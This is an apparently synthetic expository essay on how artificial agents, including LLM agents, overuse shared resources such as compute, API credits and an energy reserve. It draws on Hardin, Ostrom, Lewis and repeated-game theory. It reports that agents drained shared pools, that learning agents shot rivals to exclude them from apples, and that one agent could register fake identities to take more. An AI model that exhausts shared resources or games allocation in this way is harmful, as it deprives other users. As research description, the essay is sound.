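# Voluntary conventions for shared resources among artificial agents, and when individual goals must yield

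## How agents overuse a shared resource

A common-pool resource is a shared resource that is hard to keep users out of, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fishing grounds, forests and groundwater are the standard examples. They are prone to overuse because people who each take what makes sense for themselves can together take more than the resource replaces, and end up with less than they could have had. This outcome is usually called the tragedy of the commons, a name that comes from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin.

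Artificial agents can also overuse a shared resource. An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions to pursue a goal. In recent work it is often an LLM agent, a large language model that does this repeatedly. When several agents draw on one limited resource, they can exhaust it even if each does exactly what its operator asked. The practical question is whether the agents can prevent this through a pattern of restraint that no outsider enforces, and what must be true of the agents and the resource for that restraint to last.

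### Commons inside computer systems

A shared compute cluster is the most familiar case. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, model users who send jobs to shared servers of different speeds. A server that can process μ jobs per second and receives λ jobs per second takes on average 1/(μ − λ) seconds to return a job. With a capacity of 10 jobs per second, it returns a job in an average of 0.2 seconds at a load of 5, one second at a load of 9, and ten seconds at 9.9. Each user spreads its work to keep its own wait short and ignores the delay its jobs add for everyone else. Kishor and Niyogi prove that such users load the fast servers more heavily than a central planner would, and never use more servers than the planner. In some cases, the ratio of the users' average wait to the average wait under the planner grows without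 bound.

Still, an overloaded cluster recovers its full capacity quickly once jobs stop arriving and the queue clears. Other resources have a stock, an amount available at a given time that shrinks with use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of an organisation whose agents share a pool of credits that refills once a day. The credits are for an API (an interface through which one program requests services from another). Each agent calls the service whenever a call helps with its task, since saving credits does nothing for that task. The pool runs out well before the refill, and all the agents stall, including those that used the service sparingly.

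The API credits refill by the same amount each day regardless of how much the agents used the day before, but the renewal of an energy reserve can depend on how much is left. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reserve shared by four LLM agents, each in the role of an electricity user with a surplus by day and a need for power at night. The reserve renews slowly when it is nearly empty or nearly full, and fastest in between. Agents that draw it down too far therefore lose both the energy they took and some of the energy that would have replaced it. The same pattern of renewal makes fisheries collapse, and it is the one that matters most here.

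Keeping a trawler off the open sea is expensive, but the owner of an API can cut off an agent by revoking its key. Many computing resources are commons only because the owner chose not to ration them, or because the agents belong to different organisations and no single owner has authority over them all. Sometimes the owner can also buy more capacity. The computer scientist Nick Jennings points out in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence* that supplying more of a resource ends a conflict over it, but doesn't end a conflict between goals. Voluntary restraint becomes interesting when no one can cut agents off or add capacity.

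### A lake of 100 units

A small example makes the remaining terms precise. A lake starts full with 100 units of fish, and five agents fish it in rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 units.

Suppose each of the five agents takes 10. Together they take 50, and the remaining 50 double to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, they take 60, and the remaining 40 double to only 80, so the next round starts with less.

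| Round | Stock at start, 10 each | Total taken | Stock at start, 12 each | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 (the agents want 60) |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is empty in round three. At that point the greedier agents are slightly ahead, with 32 units each against 30 for the less greedy agents, but from round four on they are behind.

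The sustainable yield is the most that agents can take each round without shrinking the stock. In this lake it is half the stock at the start of the round, so it falls from 50 units at a stock of 100 to 40 at a stock of 80 and 20 at a stock of 40. Agents overuse the lake when their total take exceeds the sustainable yield. The agents that want 12 units each never raise their demands, but the yield falls, so the gap between it and the 60 units they want in total doubles every round, from 10 units to 20 to 40.

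The largest possible regrowth, here 50 units, is the maximum sustainable yield. It occurs when 50 units stay in the water and double to 100, the lake's capacity. If 60 stay, only 40 can grow back before the lake is full, and if 40 stay, they double and add only 40. The energy reserve renews along a smoother curve, which biologists call logistic, and its renewal also peaks when the stock is at half of capacity.

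Taking too little is also wasteful. If the agents take 8 units each, the lake still starts every round at 100, so they forgo 10 units a round with no benefit to later rounds. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), a study of learning agents that share a resource, describes both failures, low welfare from too much caution and depletion from too little. The amount agents can safely take also depends on the current stock. If they take 12 each in round one and then go back to 10, they start round two with 80 units, round three with 60 and round four with 20, and then the lake is empty. To bring the lake back to 100 by round three, they would have to take only 6 each in round two.

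An agent can gain by taking 12 units when the other four keep to 10. The total catch is then 52, which leaves 48 units in the lake, and the next round starts at 96. To refill the lake, the group must now take 46 units instead of 50. If the five share that cut equally, each gets 9.2. Over the two rounds, the agent that took more gets 21.2 units instead of 20, because it keeps all of its extra catch but bears only a fifth of the later cut. The other four get 19.2 each instead of 20, and the group as a whole gets 2 units less.

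Economists compare two benchmarks. The group optimum is the total use that gives the agents the most together. For the lake, with many rounds ahead, it is 50 units per round. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, and it may differ from the group optimum. If the lake is under open access, anyone may take any amount. Suppose every agent tries to take everything it can. An agent that held back would save no fish, because the other four would take what it left. Grabbing is therefore an equilibrium, but a bad one, because each agent gets 20 units once, while a restrained agent's total catch would pass 20 units in round three.

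Taking 10 units each may be an equilibrium as well as grabbing, depending on how the others would respond to a breach and on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values next round's payoff relative to this round's. An agent with a discount factor near 0 has little reason to leave fish in the water under any arrangement. If the factor is near 1, the agent values a lasting lake far more than one extra catch, so the threat of losing the lake gives it a reason to hold back.

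### Convention, voluntary measure, sanction and law

People use these words loosely, and much of the disagreement about restraint turns on which of them is meant.

A convention is a pattern of use that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, with no outside enforcer. This is close to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition. On the lake, "everyone takes 10" is a convention if each agent takes 10 because it expects the others to take 10.

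The broader term "voluntary measure" covers any limit on use that an agent can break without an outside penalty, whatever its reason for keeping the limit. An agent that takes 10 units a round because its operator wrote that number into its instructions follows a voluntary measure, and it will keep doing so even if the other four take 12. Without matching restraint from the others, total use is 58 units a round and the lake is still empty in round three. If the agents split the last catch in proportion to what they asked for, the restrained agent ends with about 29 units and each of the others with nearly 35.

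Agents may also talk about what they will do. A promise to take 10 is cheap talk if making it doesn't affect the agent's payoff and nothing binds the agent to keep it. Cheap talk can still help start a convention because it may change what the agents expect of each other, but an agent that plans to take 12 can make the same promise.

A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent for breaking a limit. In the example above, the agent that took 12 gained 1.2 units, so a fine of 2 units would leave it worse off, provided that someone notices the breach. An outside authority can collect the fine, or the other agents can impose a penalty themselves, for instance by refusing to trade with the offender. A convention backed by penalties from the other agents still has no outside enforcer. A law, by contrast, is a limit that an authority outside the group sets and backs with sanctions. An agent may keep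 to a law even when it expects the others to break it, because it faces the penalty whatever they do.

Conventions have a good reputation in computer science partly because of their success on problems easier than sharing a resource. If everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left alone gains nothing and risks a crash. Research on LLM agents often addresses this kind of problem. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes conventions as a way for agents that cannot communicate to coordinate on an obvious option, such as which agent takes which target, under a rule they all know. The hard part there is agreeing on one pattern. On the lake, the agents may all agree that 10 is the right number, yet each can still gain in the short run by taking 12 while the rest take 10. A convention about a shared resource has to hold despite that temptation,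 and success at choosing targets or sides of the road is weak evidence that it will.

An older paper on artificial agents, Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* (1993), gives "convention" another meaning. It defines a commitment as a pledge to undertake a specified course of action, and a convention as a means of monitoring commitments in changing circumstances. Such a convention specifies when an agent should reconsider a pledge and what it should do then. In one example, an agent considers dropping a commitment once it believes that the goal is achieved, that the goal is out of reach, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone. For the lake, "I will take 10" would be the commitment, and "if a round starts below 100 units, reconsider the 10 and tell the others" would be the convention. This kind of rule is useful, as the failed return to 10 units showed, but it covers only how to revise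 promises and gives no agent a reason to make or keep one. Below, "convention" always means the pattern that agents follow because they expect others to follow it.

### How the question entered AI

Early research in distributed AI, now called multi-agent systems, was mainly about splitting one problem among several programs that shared an aim, so the programs had no conflicting interests. Researchers later turned to agents with goals of their own. The programme of a 1991 workshop in Kaiserslautern, *Modeling Autonomous Agents and Multi Agent Worlds*, already lists limited resources and competing goals among the causes of problems when such agents share an environment.

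Two years later, in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems* (1993), Roy Turner connected this to the commons. He argued that rational agents who use a shared resource near its capacity will ruin it, and that agents in a distributed AI system would face the same problem. He discussed several possible solutions, including conventions, privatizing the resource, and "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", a phrase from Hardin's essay. He also hoped that solutions from AI testbeds would help people understand fisheries, the preservation of whales and rainforests, and climate change.

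Privatization would divide the lake into five ponds of 20 units, one for each agent. An agent could still take 10 units a round forever, and an agent that took 12 would empty only its own pond, in round three. But many resources, such as transmission lines, do not divide so neatly. Under mutual coercion, the agents would agree in advance on a fine that binds all of them. A convention requires neither dividing the resource nor imposing fines, so it is the simplest of the three to set up but probably the easiest to break.

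Turner's phrase "near its capacity" matters because a plentiful resource creates no conflict. The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provides a modern test of Turner's prediction. They told each LLM agent to maintain its own electricity service, gave it no instruction to preserve the reserve and no means of communication, and varied how fast the reserve renewed itself. Groups built on small or mid-range models from three companies (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) all preserved the reserve when their combined demand was at or below its peak renewal, and all drew it down when demand was higher. In the harshest condition, requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak renewal, and by rounds five to seven the typical reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest. Turner's prediction looks right in direction but somewhat too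 pessimistic about how much demand a resource can bear before it declines, at least for agents with a fixed amount of demand to meet. Agents that could always use one more unit, like those on the lake, would have no such limit on their demand.

Failure can come from limited information as well as from competing goals. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, studied large collections of programs that act at different times on local information, which may be uncertain or out of date. He showed that cooperation can be hard to sustain among them even when the designer built the whole system for a single overall goal. On the lake, five agents devoted to its survival would still empty it if they all believed that it could spare a total of 60 units a round, because each would take more than the sustainable catch of 10.

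People often do better than the simplest theory predicts. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind noted in 2017 that human societies sometimes find the good outcome, although theory predicts that self-interested users will generally miss it. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* adds that people have repeatedly organised themselves to save a common resource without outside incentives, though the conditions for success may become more demanding as the stakes rise. Conventions may therefore also work among artificial agents, and the main question is under what conditions.

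According to one strict claim, a convention can protect a shared resource only if two conditions hold. First, each agent's own goal must be a subordinate goal, one that the agent pursues only so far as preserving the resource allows. Second, there must be little uncertainty about the resource (how large it is, how fast it renews or where it collapses) and about whether other agents are following the convention (compliance uncertainty). One can object that these conditions are too demanding of agents, or that conventions may fail even when both are met.

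Three positions follow from this dispute:

- **Restraint needs enforcement.** Agents that hold back will lose out to agents that do not, so a limit on use must come with penalties or controls from outside, as Reid and colleagues maintain.
- **Long-run self-interest is enough.** Agents that will need the resource again, and that give later rounds enough weight, can keep to a convention because breaking it would cost them more than it brings.
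- **Individual goals must yield.** A convention is safe only among agents that put the resource before their own tasks, a view close to that of *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), according to which agents must focus on the utility of the whole system to avoid the tragedy.

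## The case that restraint needs enforcement

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay is the main source of the view that voluntary restraint cannot protect a shared resource. Hardin was writing about population growth, and he used a pasture to explain why he expected appeals for restraint to fail. He took the example from William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on it in the 1830s.

### Hardin's herders

The pasture is open to all, and each herder wants to earn as much as possible. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 3. The owner's share of the damage is 0.3, so the owner ends up 0.7 better off, though the ten together are 2 worse off. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3.

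More generally, let n be the number of herders, b the gain from an extra animal and c the total damage it does. Adding the animal benefits its owner if b is greater than c/n, but it hurts the group if c is greater than b. The more herders there are, the more damage an animal can do and still benefit its owner. Seeing the danger doesn't help much, because a herder who removes an animal gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 in better grazing, or nothing if a neighbour fills the gap.

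Hardin also thought that appealing to conscience would make things worse over time. If a government asks people to have fewer children, for example, some will comply and others won't. Those who don't will have more children, and if children tend to take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, the next generation will contain fewer people who would heed the appeal. He also thought such appeals leave people without a good choice, because those who ignore them face open blame and those who heed them suspect that everyone else takes them for fools.

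Hardin saw two ways to prevent the ruin of a commons, private property and mutual coercion, both of which Turner later considered for AI systems. He conceded that private property is often unfair but preferred unfairness to ruin. Mutual coercion needs the consent of most of the people affected, and it can be mild. Parking meters and fines, for example, ration space in a town centre without relying on drivers' good will.

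### The same argument for AI agents

Reid and colleagues apply the selection argument to organisations whose agents share an environment. When agents deal with each other repeatedly and their rewards depend on how much value they extract, the agents that extract the most do best, whether or not their owners approve. An organisation that sets its agents to spare a shared resource soon falls behind organisations that don't. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared framework has to enforce limits, for example through prices, quotas or automatic brakes that slow every agent once total use passes a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents cannot game it.

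Selection against restraint could work quickly. Suppose half of a large population of agents take 10 units a round and the other half take 12, and that after each round operators copy the two setups in proportion to each setup's total catch. The restrained share falls from 50% to about 45% after one round, 41% after two and 10% after twelve. Hardin's version needed human generations, but an operator can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon. This can happen even if no operator wants the resource gone, as long as they notice which setup brings in more and copy it.

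The calculation assumes that operators compare agents on the same lake. If they compare lakes instead, restraint does better. After ten rounds, each agent on the restrained lake from the earlier example has caught 100 units, while each agent on the greedy lake has caught only 32, all by round three. Selection between groups can therefore favour restraint even though selection within a group works against it, provided that greedy agents cannot move on to the next full lake. Researchers have begun to study which pressure is stronger by simulating users who choose among agents. Reid and colleagues argue mainly from theory on this point. The simulation they cite found that LLM agents depleted a resource under neutral instructions, which is different from finding that restrained agents lose out to greedy ones.

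### Twelve agents and a supply of apples

In an older experiment, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put twelve learning agents on a map dotted with apples without telling them how to treat the resource (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, 2017). Each agent earned rewards only for the apples it collected itself. Apples grew back faster where others remained nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance of regrowth per time step with more than four apples close by, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and no chance with none. An area the agents stripped bare therefore stayed bare until the game reset after 1,000 steps.

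The agents began by moving at random, and each learned independently by trial and error. They could also fire a beam that took any agent it hit out of the game for 25 steps. A hit brought neither agent a reward or a penalty, but the agent that was hit could not collect apples while it was out.

The apples stayed plentiful for about 900 games. Then the agents became good at finding them, and the harvest collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as they had when moving at random, and the map was empty about halfway through each game. A single agent alone on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from sharing and not from the learning method.

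The harvest began to recover around game 1,500, eventually rising slightly above its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other. With some of them out of the game at any moment, fewer were collecting apples, so the apples could regrow fast enough to keep up. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest. This resembles the private property Hardin discussed, and it led to the unfairness he expected. Rewards became more unequal on maps with walled areas that each had a single entrance. When one of those areas was also richer than the others, the first agent to learn to keep rivals out gained a lead, and the other agents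 never caught up.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Hardin's. Exclusion saved the apples, but the agents excluded one another without any outside authority. They did not use the beam to enforce a rule, since they shot competitors whether or not those competitors had taken too much. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all of them to use it, even though the average harvest would have been highest if seven agents had not.

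The agents also had no way to talk or make promises, and they could not tell one another apart, so they could not single out a greedy agent and respond to it. They were small networks trained from scratch, whereas today's LLM agents have been trained on a great deal of text about overfishing. The 2017 results show what can happen when learning agents have almost no means of reaching an agreement, but they are weak evidence about agents that can negotiate.

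### Holding back alone and holding back together

The apple collectors' situation was very close to a game that the philosopher Baylor Johnson (2003) describes in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*. In Johnson's game, players care only about what they get from the resource, they can communicate only by using more or less of it, and they can take whatever the others leave. Players under those rules ruin the resource. Real people usually avoid this because they have other motives and can talk to each other.

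Johnson uses this to attack the common moral view that each user should cut back to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, whatever the others actually do. He argues that the only reason to cut back is to save the resource, so a user whose restraint cannot reasonably be expected to help save it has no duty to cut back. The user's duty is to work for a collective agreement and, once there is one, to keep to it even if that requires sacrifice or some others cheat. In the lake example, the agent that took 10 units while the other four took 12 did not save the lake. If all five agree to take 10, each agent's restraint is part of a plan that saves the lake.

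In one objection, a crowd buries an innocent person under pebbles, though no single pebble does any harm. Johnson's reasoning seems to imply that nobody would have to stop throwing. He replies that people have already agreed not to contribute to the death of innocents, while the users of a newly strained resource have no agreement yet, since their use was harmless until recently. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because most people would think it wrong to throw a pebble even where no such agreement existed.

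Elizabeth Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, accepts Johnson's conclusion but adds a reason that handles such cases better. Johnson's duty is a positive duty to promote the common good, which bystanders also have. Kahn argues that users have a negative duty as well, to avoid contributing to harm. She doesn't think this forbids all use, because a herder could be sure of contributing nothing only by removing every animal, which would leave that herder as badly off as the collapse of the pasture would. Instead, users must take reasonable precautions, as the organiser of a fireworks display must, and here the sensible precaution is to try to set up an agreement. Users owe more effort than bystanders because their own use is part of the threat.

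Kahn also answers the philosopher Marion Hourdequin, who argues that users must also cut back on their own. Cutting back without an agreement works only if nearly everyone does it, whereas a critical mass of users can set up an agreement and a way of checking that others keep to it. It is also unclear how much each user should cut. On the lake, 10 units each looked fair because the five agents were identical, but with different tasks one might need 6 and another 14. Still, Kahn thinks restraint can help a norm form when users explain it and express disapproval of those who don't follow. She also accepts that if only use above a fair share counts as contributing to the harm, users whose attempts at an agreement fail must cut back anyway.

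The organisations that run AI agents would bear these duties. An organisation that depends on a shared service should press for common limits, and quietly lowering its own use would be a poor substitute. Johnson similarly doesn't expect firms to accept a competitive disadvantage voluntarily, but he condemns those that oppose rules binding everyone.

Johnson only partly supports the case for enforcement. He expects any successful agreement to include monitoring and sanctions, but he doubts they are enough. He writes that an agreement will probably fail unless most participants feel bound by it even when they could cheat unnoticed.

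### Hardin's pasture and real pastures

Many communities have made such agreements. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence from the 22 years since Hardin's essay. They distinguish open-access resources from those owned privately, by the state, or by a community that excludes outsiders and regulates its own members' use. Hardin's pasture is open access, but most historical English commons were reserved for certain villagers, and villages often limited how many animals each could graze.

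Feeny and colleagues trace Hardin's gloomy conclusion to four assumptions: access is open, nothing constrains individual behaviour, demand exceeds supply, and the users cannot change the rules. Where these hold, the evidence supports him. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon and nearly wiped out the bison. But herders who see their yields fall for several years are likely to meet, restrict access and agree on limits, with mixed results.

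The fishers of Alanya in Turkey grew in number and came into conflict more often. They spaced out the fishing sites, drew lots for starting positions and then rotated, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. All the licensed fishers helped create and maintain this system, though only half belonged to the cooperative that ran it.

Hardin's remedies, state control and private ownership, also have a mixed record. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 to stop deforestation. Villagers lost control of forests that they had often managed together, the state could not keep people out, and deforestation sped up. Private ownership can fail even with perfect enforcement if the resource grows more slowly than the owner's money would elsewhere. Feeny and colleagues cite a calculation for the Antarctic blue whale, whose sustainable yield is probably no more than 5% of the stock a year. At that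 rate, an owner with whales worth 1 million could earn at most 50,000 a year indefinitely, while selling them all and investing the proceeds at 7% would bring in 70,000 a year.

This evidence refutes the claim that only private owners or the state can save a commons, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that restraint needs some kind of enforcement. Japanese villages that kept their forests and meadows in use for generations had guards and a schedule of fines. Lobster fishers in Maine defended their territories with threats and covert violence, without legal backing. In her field studies, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom likewise found monitoring and graduated penalties in commons that lasted. In most of these cases the users enforced the rules themselves. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion" can include this, although Feeny and colleagues think he had governments in mind.

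### When anyone can enter

Nearly all the successful communities could keep strangers out, which many computer systems cannot do. On Indigenous hunting and fishing grounds around James Bay in Canada, for example, the communal system collapsed when outsiders moved in and recovered when the community could exclude them again. This happened at least twice after the start of the nineteenth century.

Open entry can defeat a convention even if nobody breaks it. Suppose newcomers to the lake all respect the limit and share the 50 units equally with the agents already there. With ten agents, each gets 5 units. If fishing uses up 2 units per agent each round, joining is worthwhile until there are 25 agents, when each catches only the 2 units it uses up. The lake is still full, but the agents gain nothing from it. A newcomer that ignores the limit does more damage. If the original five keep to 10 units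 each and a sixth agent takes another 10, the total is 60 and the lake is empty in round three.

An agent can also enter several times under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If one of the five agents registers five extra identities and the group shares equally among ten names, that agent gets 30 units and the other four get 5 each. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over 1.5 million registered agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners. Many of those agents may have been there for ordinary reasons, but a quota per agent would do little to limit each owner's share there unless someone first tied each agent to a verified person or organisation.

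So Hardin's argument holds for systems that any agent can enter, as long as demand is also high enough that others use whatever one agent gives up. But Johnson points out that when one person emits less carbon dioxide, nobody else gains a reason to emit more. Similarly, agents with a fixed amount of work won't call a service more often just because another agent calls it less, so restraint by some of them does relieve the resource.

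Enforcement is hard to provide in open systems too. Reid and colleagues count the lack of a convening authority among the risks of open environments, where no one has the standing to issue identities to all agents or shut them down, and common standards cover only those who choose to adopt them. An outside enforcer would first need control of something agents cannot do without, such as access to the servers or the payment system. In the meantime, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to keep their own agents on infrastructure that already has some governance. This partly protects the organisation, but not a resource that other agents can still reach from outside.

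## The case that long-run self-interest is enough

Even when no one can police a shared resource, the agents' own interests might protect it. Each agent would keep its own goal, and limiting its use of the resource would be a good way to pursue that goal.

### Conventions that nobody gains by breaking

The easiest case is a pattern that benefits each agent in every round. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built his account of convention on such patterns, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes that account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. In one of his examples, four campers keep searching the same ground for firewood, so they agree that each will go in a different direction. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them. Each man still goes in his own direction, because there he has the ground to himself.

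Lewis calls an outcome like this a coordination equilibrium, meaning that no agent would have done better if any one agent, itself included, had acted differently.

Turn-taking between fishing spots can pass this test. *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes a rotation in Alanya in which every boat moves one site east each day from September to January, then moves west until May. Suppose two boats share two sites, one with fish worth 10 a day and the other with fish worth 6, and boats at the same site split the catch equally. The boat assigned to the poor site gets 6. If it goes to the good site instead, both boats lose, because it gets only 5 and the other boat's catch drops from 10 to 5.

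This depends on the payoffs. If the good site were worth 14, an intruder would get 7 instead of 6, and the rotation would need some defence. In Alanya, the fisher whose turn it is at a good site is almost certain to be there early and catch any intruder. The other fishers take his side because they want their own turns respected. Ostrom reports that infractions were few and that the fishers dealt with them easily at the local coffeehouse.

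A cap on total catch fails Lewis's test. If four agents on the lake take 10 units each, the fifth can take 12 and is 2 units better off that round. Its extra catch doesn't conflict with anyone else's, since no other agent was about to catch those two units. Every agent taking as much as it can is an equilibrium, but not a coordination equilibrium, because each agent would be better off if one of the others took less. Turn-taking cannot replace the cap, since the rules in Alanya settle where each boat fishes but don't limit its catch.

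One of Lewis's examples involves a scarce resource, grazing land that people divide into portions. He assumes that nobody ever thinks it worthwhile to take someone else's portion, because the struggle, the bad example it would set and the general loss of confidence always outweigh the gain. Some of these harms would come later. Similarly, in his example of firms that keep their prices in line, a firm that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. So even in Lewis's own examples, what agents expect in later rounds helps to keep the convention going.

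### How repetition can make restraint pay

Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) note in *The Drama of the Commons* that the tragedy of the commons follows if one assumes narrow self-interest and one-time interactions. If agents interact repeatedly, the result can change even when they are just as selfish.

Suppose every agent holds back until someone overuses the resource, then overuses it in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let c be an agent's payoff per round when everyone holds back, d its payoff in the round when it alone overuses the resource, and p its payoff per round after the convention has broken down. Overuse is tempting and the breakdown lowers payoffs, so d > c > p. Let δ be the discount factor.

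An agent that always holds back gets

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the convention gets d once and p from then on:

d + δp + δ²p + … = d + δp/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ d − δd + δp, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With c = 10, d = 20 and p = 4, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 10/16, or 0.625.

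| Discount factor | Total from restraint | Total from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.625 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 56 |

A smaller temptation makes restraint easier. If the breach brings in 12 instead of 20, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough. Restraint is harder when the breakdown is milder. With p = 8 and the original temptation of 20, the agent needs a discount factor of 0.83.

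Ostrom gives payoffs for a two-herder version of Hardin's pasture. Each gets 10 if both hold back, a herder who overgrazes alone gets 11, and both get nothing if both overgraze. If they play once, overgrazing is better for each herder whatever the other does. If they play indefinitely, restraint can be sustained if their discount factor is at least 1/11, or about 0.09, which almost any herder who cares at all about next year would meet.

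The threat has to be believable, and it is here because once everyone expects everyone else to overuse the resource, no agent gains by abandoning the punishment and holding back alone. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, use this to state a general result. If a set of choices would make every agent better off than some equilibrium of the one-round game, and the agents are patient enough, those choices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

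Hannesson (1997) points out in *Fishing as a Supergame* that the punishment doesn't have to last forever, only long enough to cancel the gain from the breach. In the example, a breach gains 10 units, and the offender loses 6 in each round of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds are enough, because 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.81 is about 10.3. With a factor of 0.7, the punishment has to last four rounds. Shorter punishments also do less damage if the agents punish by mistake.

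Slow detection weakens the threat. If the other agents need two rounds to notice a breach, the offender collects 20 twice, and the required discount factor rises from 0.625 to 0.79. If they need five rounds, it rises to 0.91.

Whether artificial agents are patient enough depends largely on how their operators set them up. An agent that pursues each task separately, with no stake in the next, has a discount factor near 0 even if its operator will need the resource for years. An agent's effective discount factor also depends on how likely it is to still be using the resource next round. If it values next round's payoff at 90% of the same payoff now but has only a 70% chance of still using the resource, its effective discount factor is 0.63, which barely meets the condition.

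Lewis's definition doesn't fit these arrangements well, because the one-round game has no coordination equilibrium. The philosopher and economist Robert Sugden still counts them as conventions of reciprocity, according to the summary of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). They fit the broader meaning of convention used here.

### How many agents can hold together

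The lake is a harder test than the example with fixed payoffs because a single agent can destroy it. When five agents take 10 units each, 50 units stay in the water. An agent that breaks the convention could take those 50 plus its own 10, leaving nothing for later. It chooses between 60 units now and 10 units a round indefinitely, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 for keeping the convention to be in its self-interest.

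With n agents, each gets 50/n units a round from restraint, but a cheater still gains 50 extra units. The condition becomes n ≤ δ/(1 − δ). The lake can therefore support a convention among at most 9 agents with a discount factor of 0.9, 19 with 0.95, and 99 with 0.99. In larger groups, each agent's share of the future benefits is worth less to it than the immediate gain from cheating.

Hannesson worked out the same kind of condition for a more realistic fishery, in which the stock grows by at most 20% a round rather than doubling, and fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarce. With low fishing costs, restraint could hold among at most 2 countries at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Raising the maximum growth rate to 50% roughly doubled these limits on the number of countries, because a faster-growing stock is worth more to keep.

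Those results depend on all the countries having the same costs. A country with lower costs can fish the stock down to a level at which the others lose money, and then keep the remaining catch. Hannesson found that even a modest cost advantage could cut the largest workable group to little more than two. Organisations that run AI agents differ in how cheaply they can use a resource, so assuming equal costs may be unrealistic for them as well.

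He was fairly optimistic about stocks that only a few coastal states share, but much less optimistic about the high seas, where anyone with a boat could fish. The prospects for cooperation also improved when each country fished its own area and the fish moved between areas only after the fishing period, because a cheater could then deplete only the part of the stock in its own waters.

### A known last round

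Suppose the agents on the lake know that they will fish for exactly ten rounds. In round ten, each agent takes as much as it can because there is no later round to protect. In round nine, the agents can foresee that this will happen whatever they do, so no threat can deter them from taking as much as they can then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to round one. Selfish agents who reason this way, and know that the others do too, will therefore take as much as they can in every round.

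This argument is known as the chainstore paradox, and the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls its lesson the "perverse unimportance of repetition". The argument applies to a hundred rounds as well as to ten. The course notes *Game Theory* explain that trigger strategies avoid this problem because the game has no fixed final period and the players always expect that it may continue.

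A fixed end date is easy to create by accident. An operator might tell its agents that a project closes on Friday, or give each a budget that will clearly run out after a certain number of calls. If the operator wants the agents to spare a shared service, it would do better to give them a stake in what is left at the end. For example, an agent that must hand over a working service on Friday has a reason to spare it even in the last round.

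The unravelling also requires each agent to be very confident that the others are selfish and reason correctly. An agent that thinks the others may keep to the convention until late in the game has a reason to do the same, because it would give up several good rounds by breaching early.

### Many conventions to choose from

The condition for restraint determines what agents could sustain, but not what they will do. With a discount factor of 0.9, five agents can share the lake equally. They could also settle on a split in which four get 5.6 units each and the fifth gets 27.6, because even 5.6 units a round is worth slightly more to a patient agent than a single grab. The wasteful pattern of 8 units each is also an equilibrium, as is grabbing everything in round one.

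Faysse (2005), in *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, reviews models in which a user with a larger stake takes more account of the damage it does, while those with smaller stakes take less. On the lake, the agent with 27.6 units has a lot to lose, but each of the other four is close to the point where cheating becomes worthwhile. A slightly lower discount factor would make all four cheat.

The agents need matching expectations to settle on one particular convention. Lewis thought that people often form these through precedent, through agreement, or because one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Equal shares may stand out in the same way to identical agents, but less so if the agents need different amounts for their tasks.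 Philosophers have objected that seeing which option stands out doesn't help an agent unless it can assume that the others will choose it.

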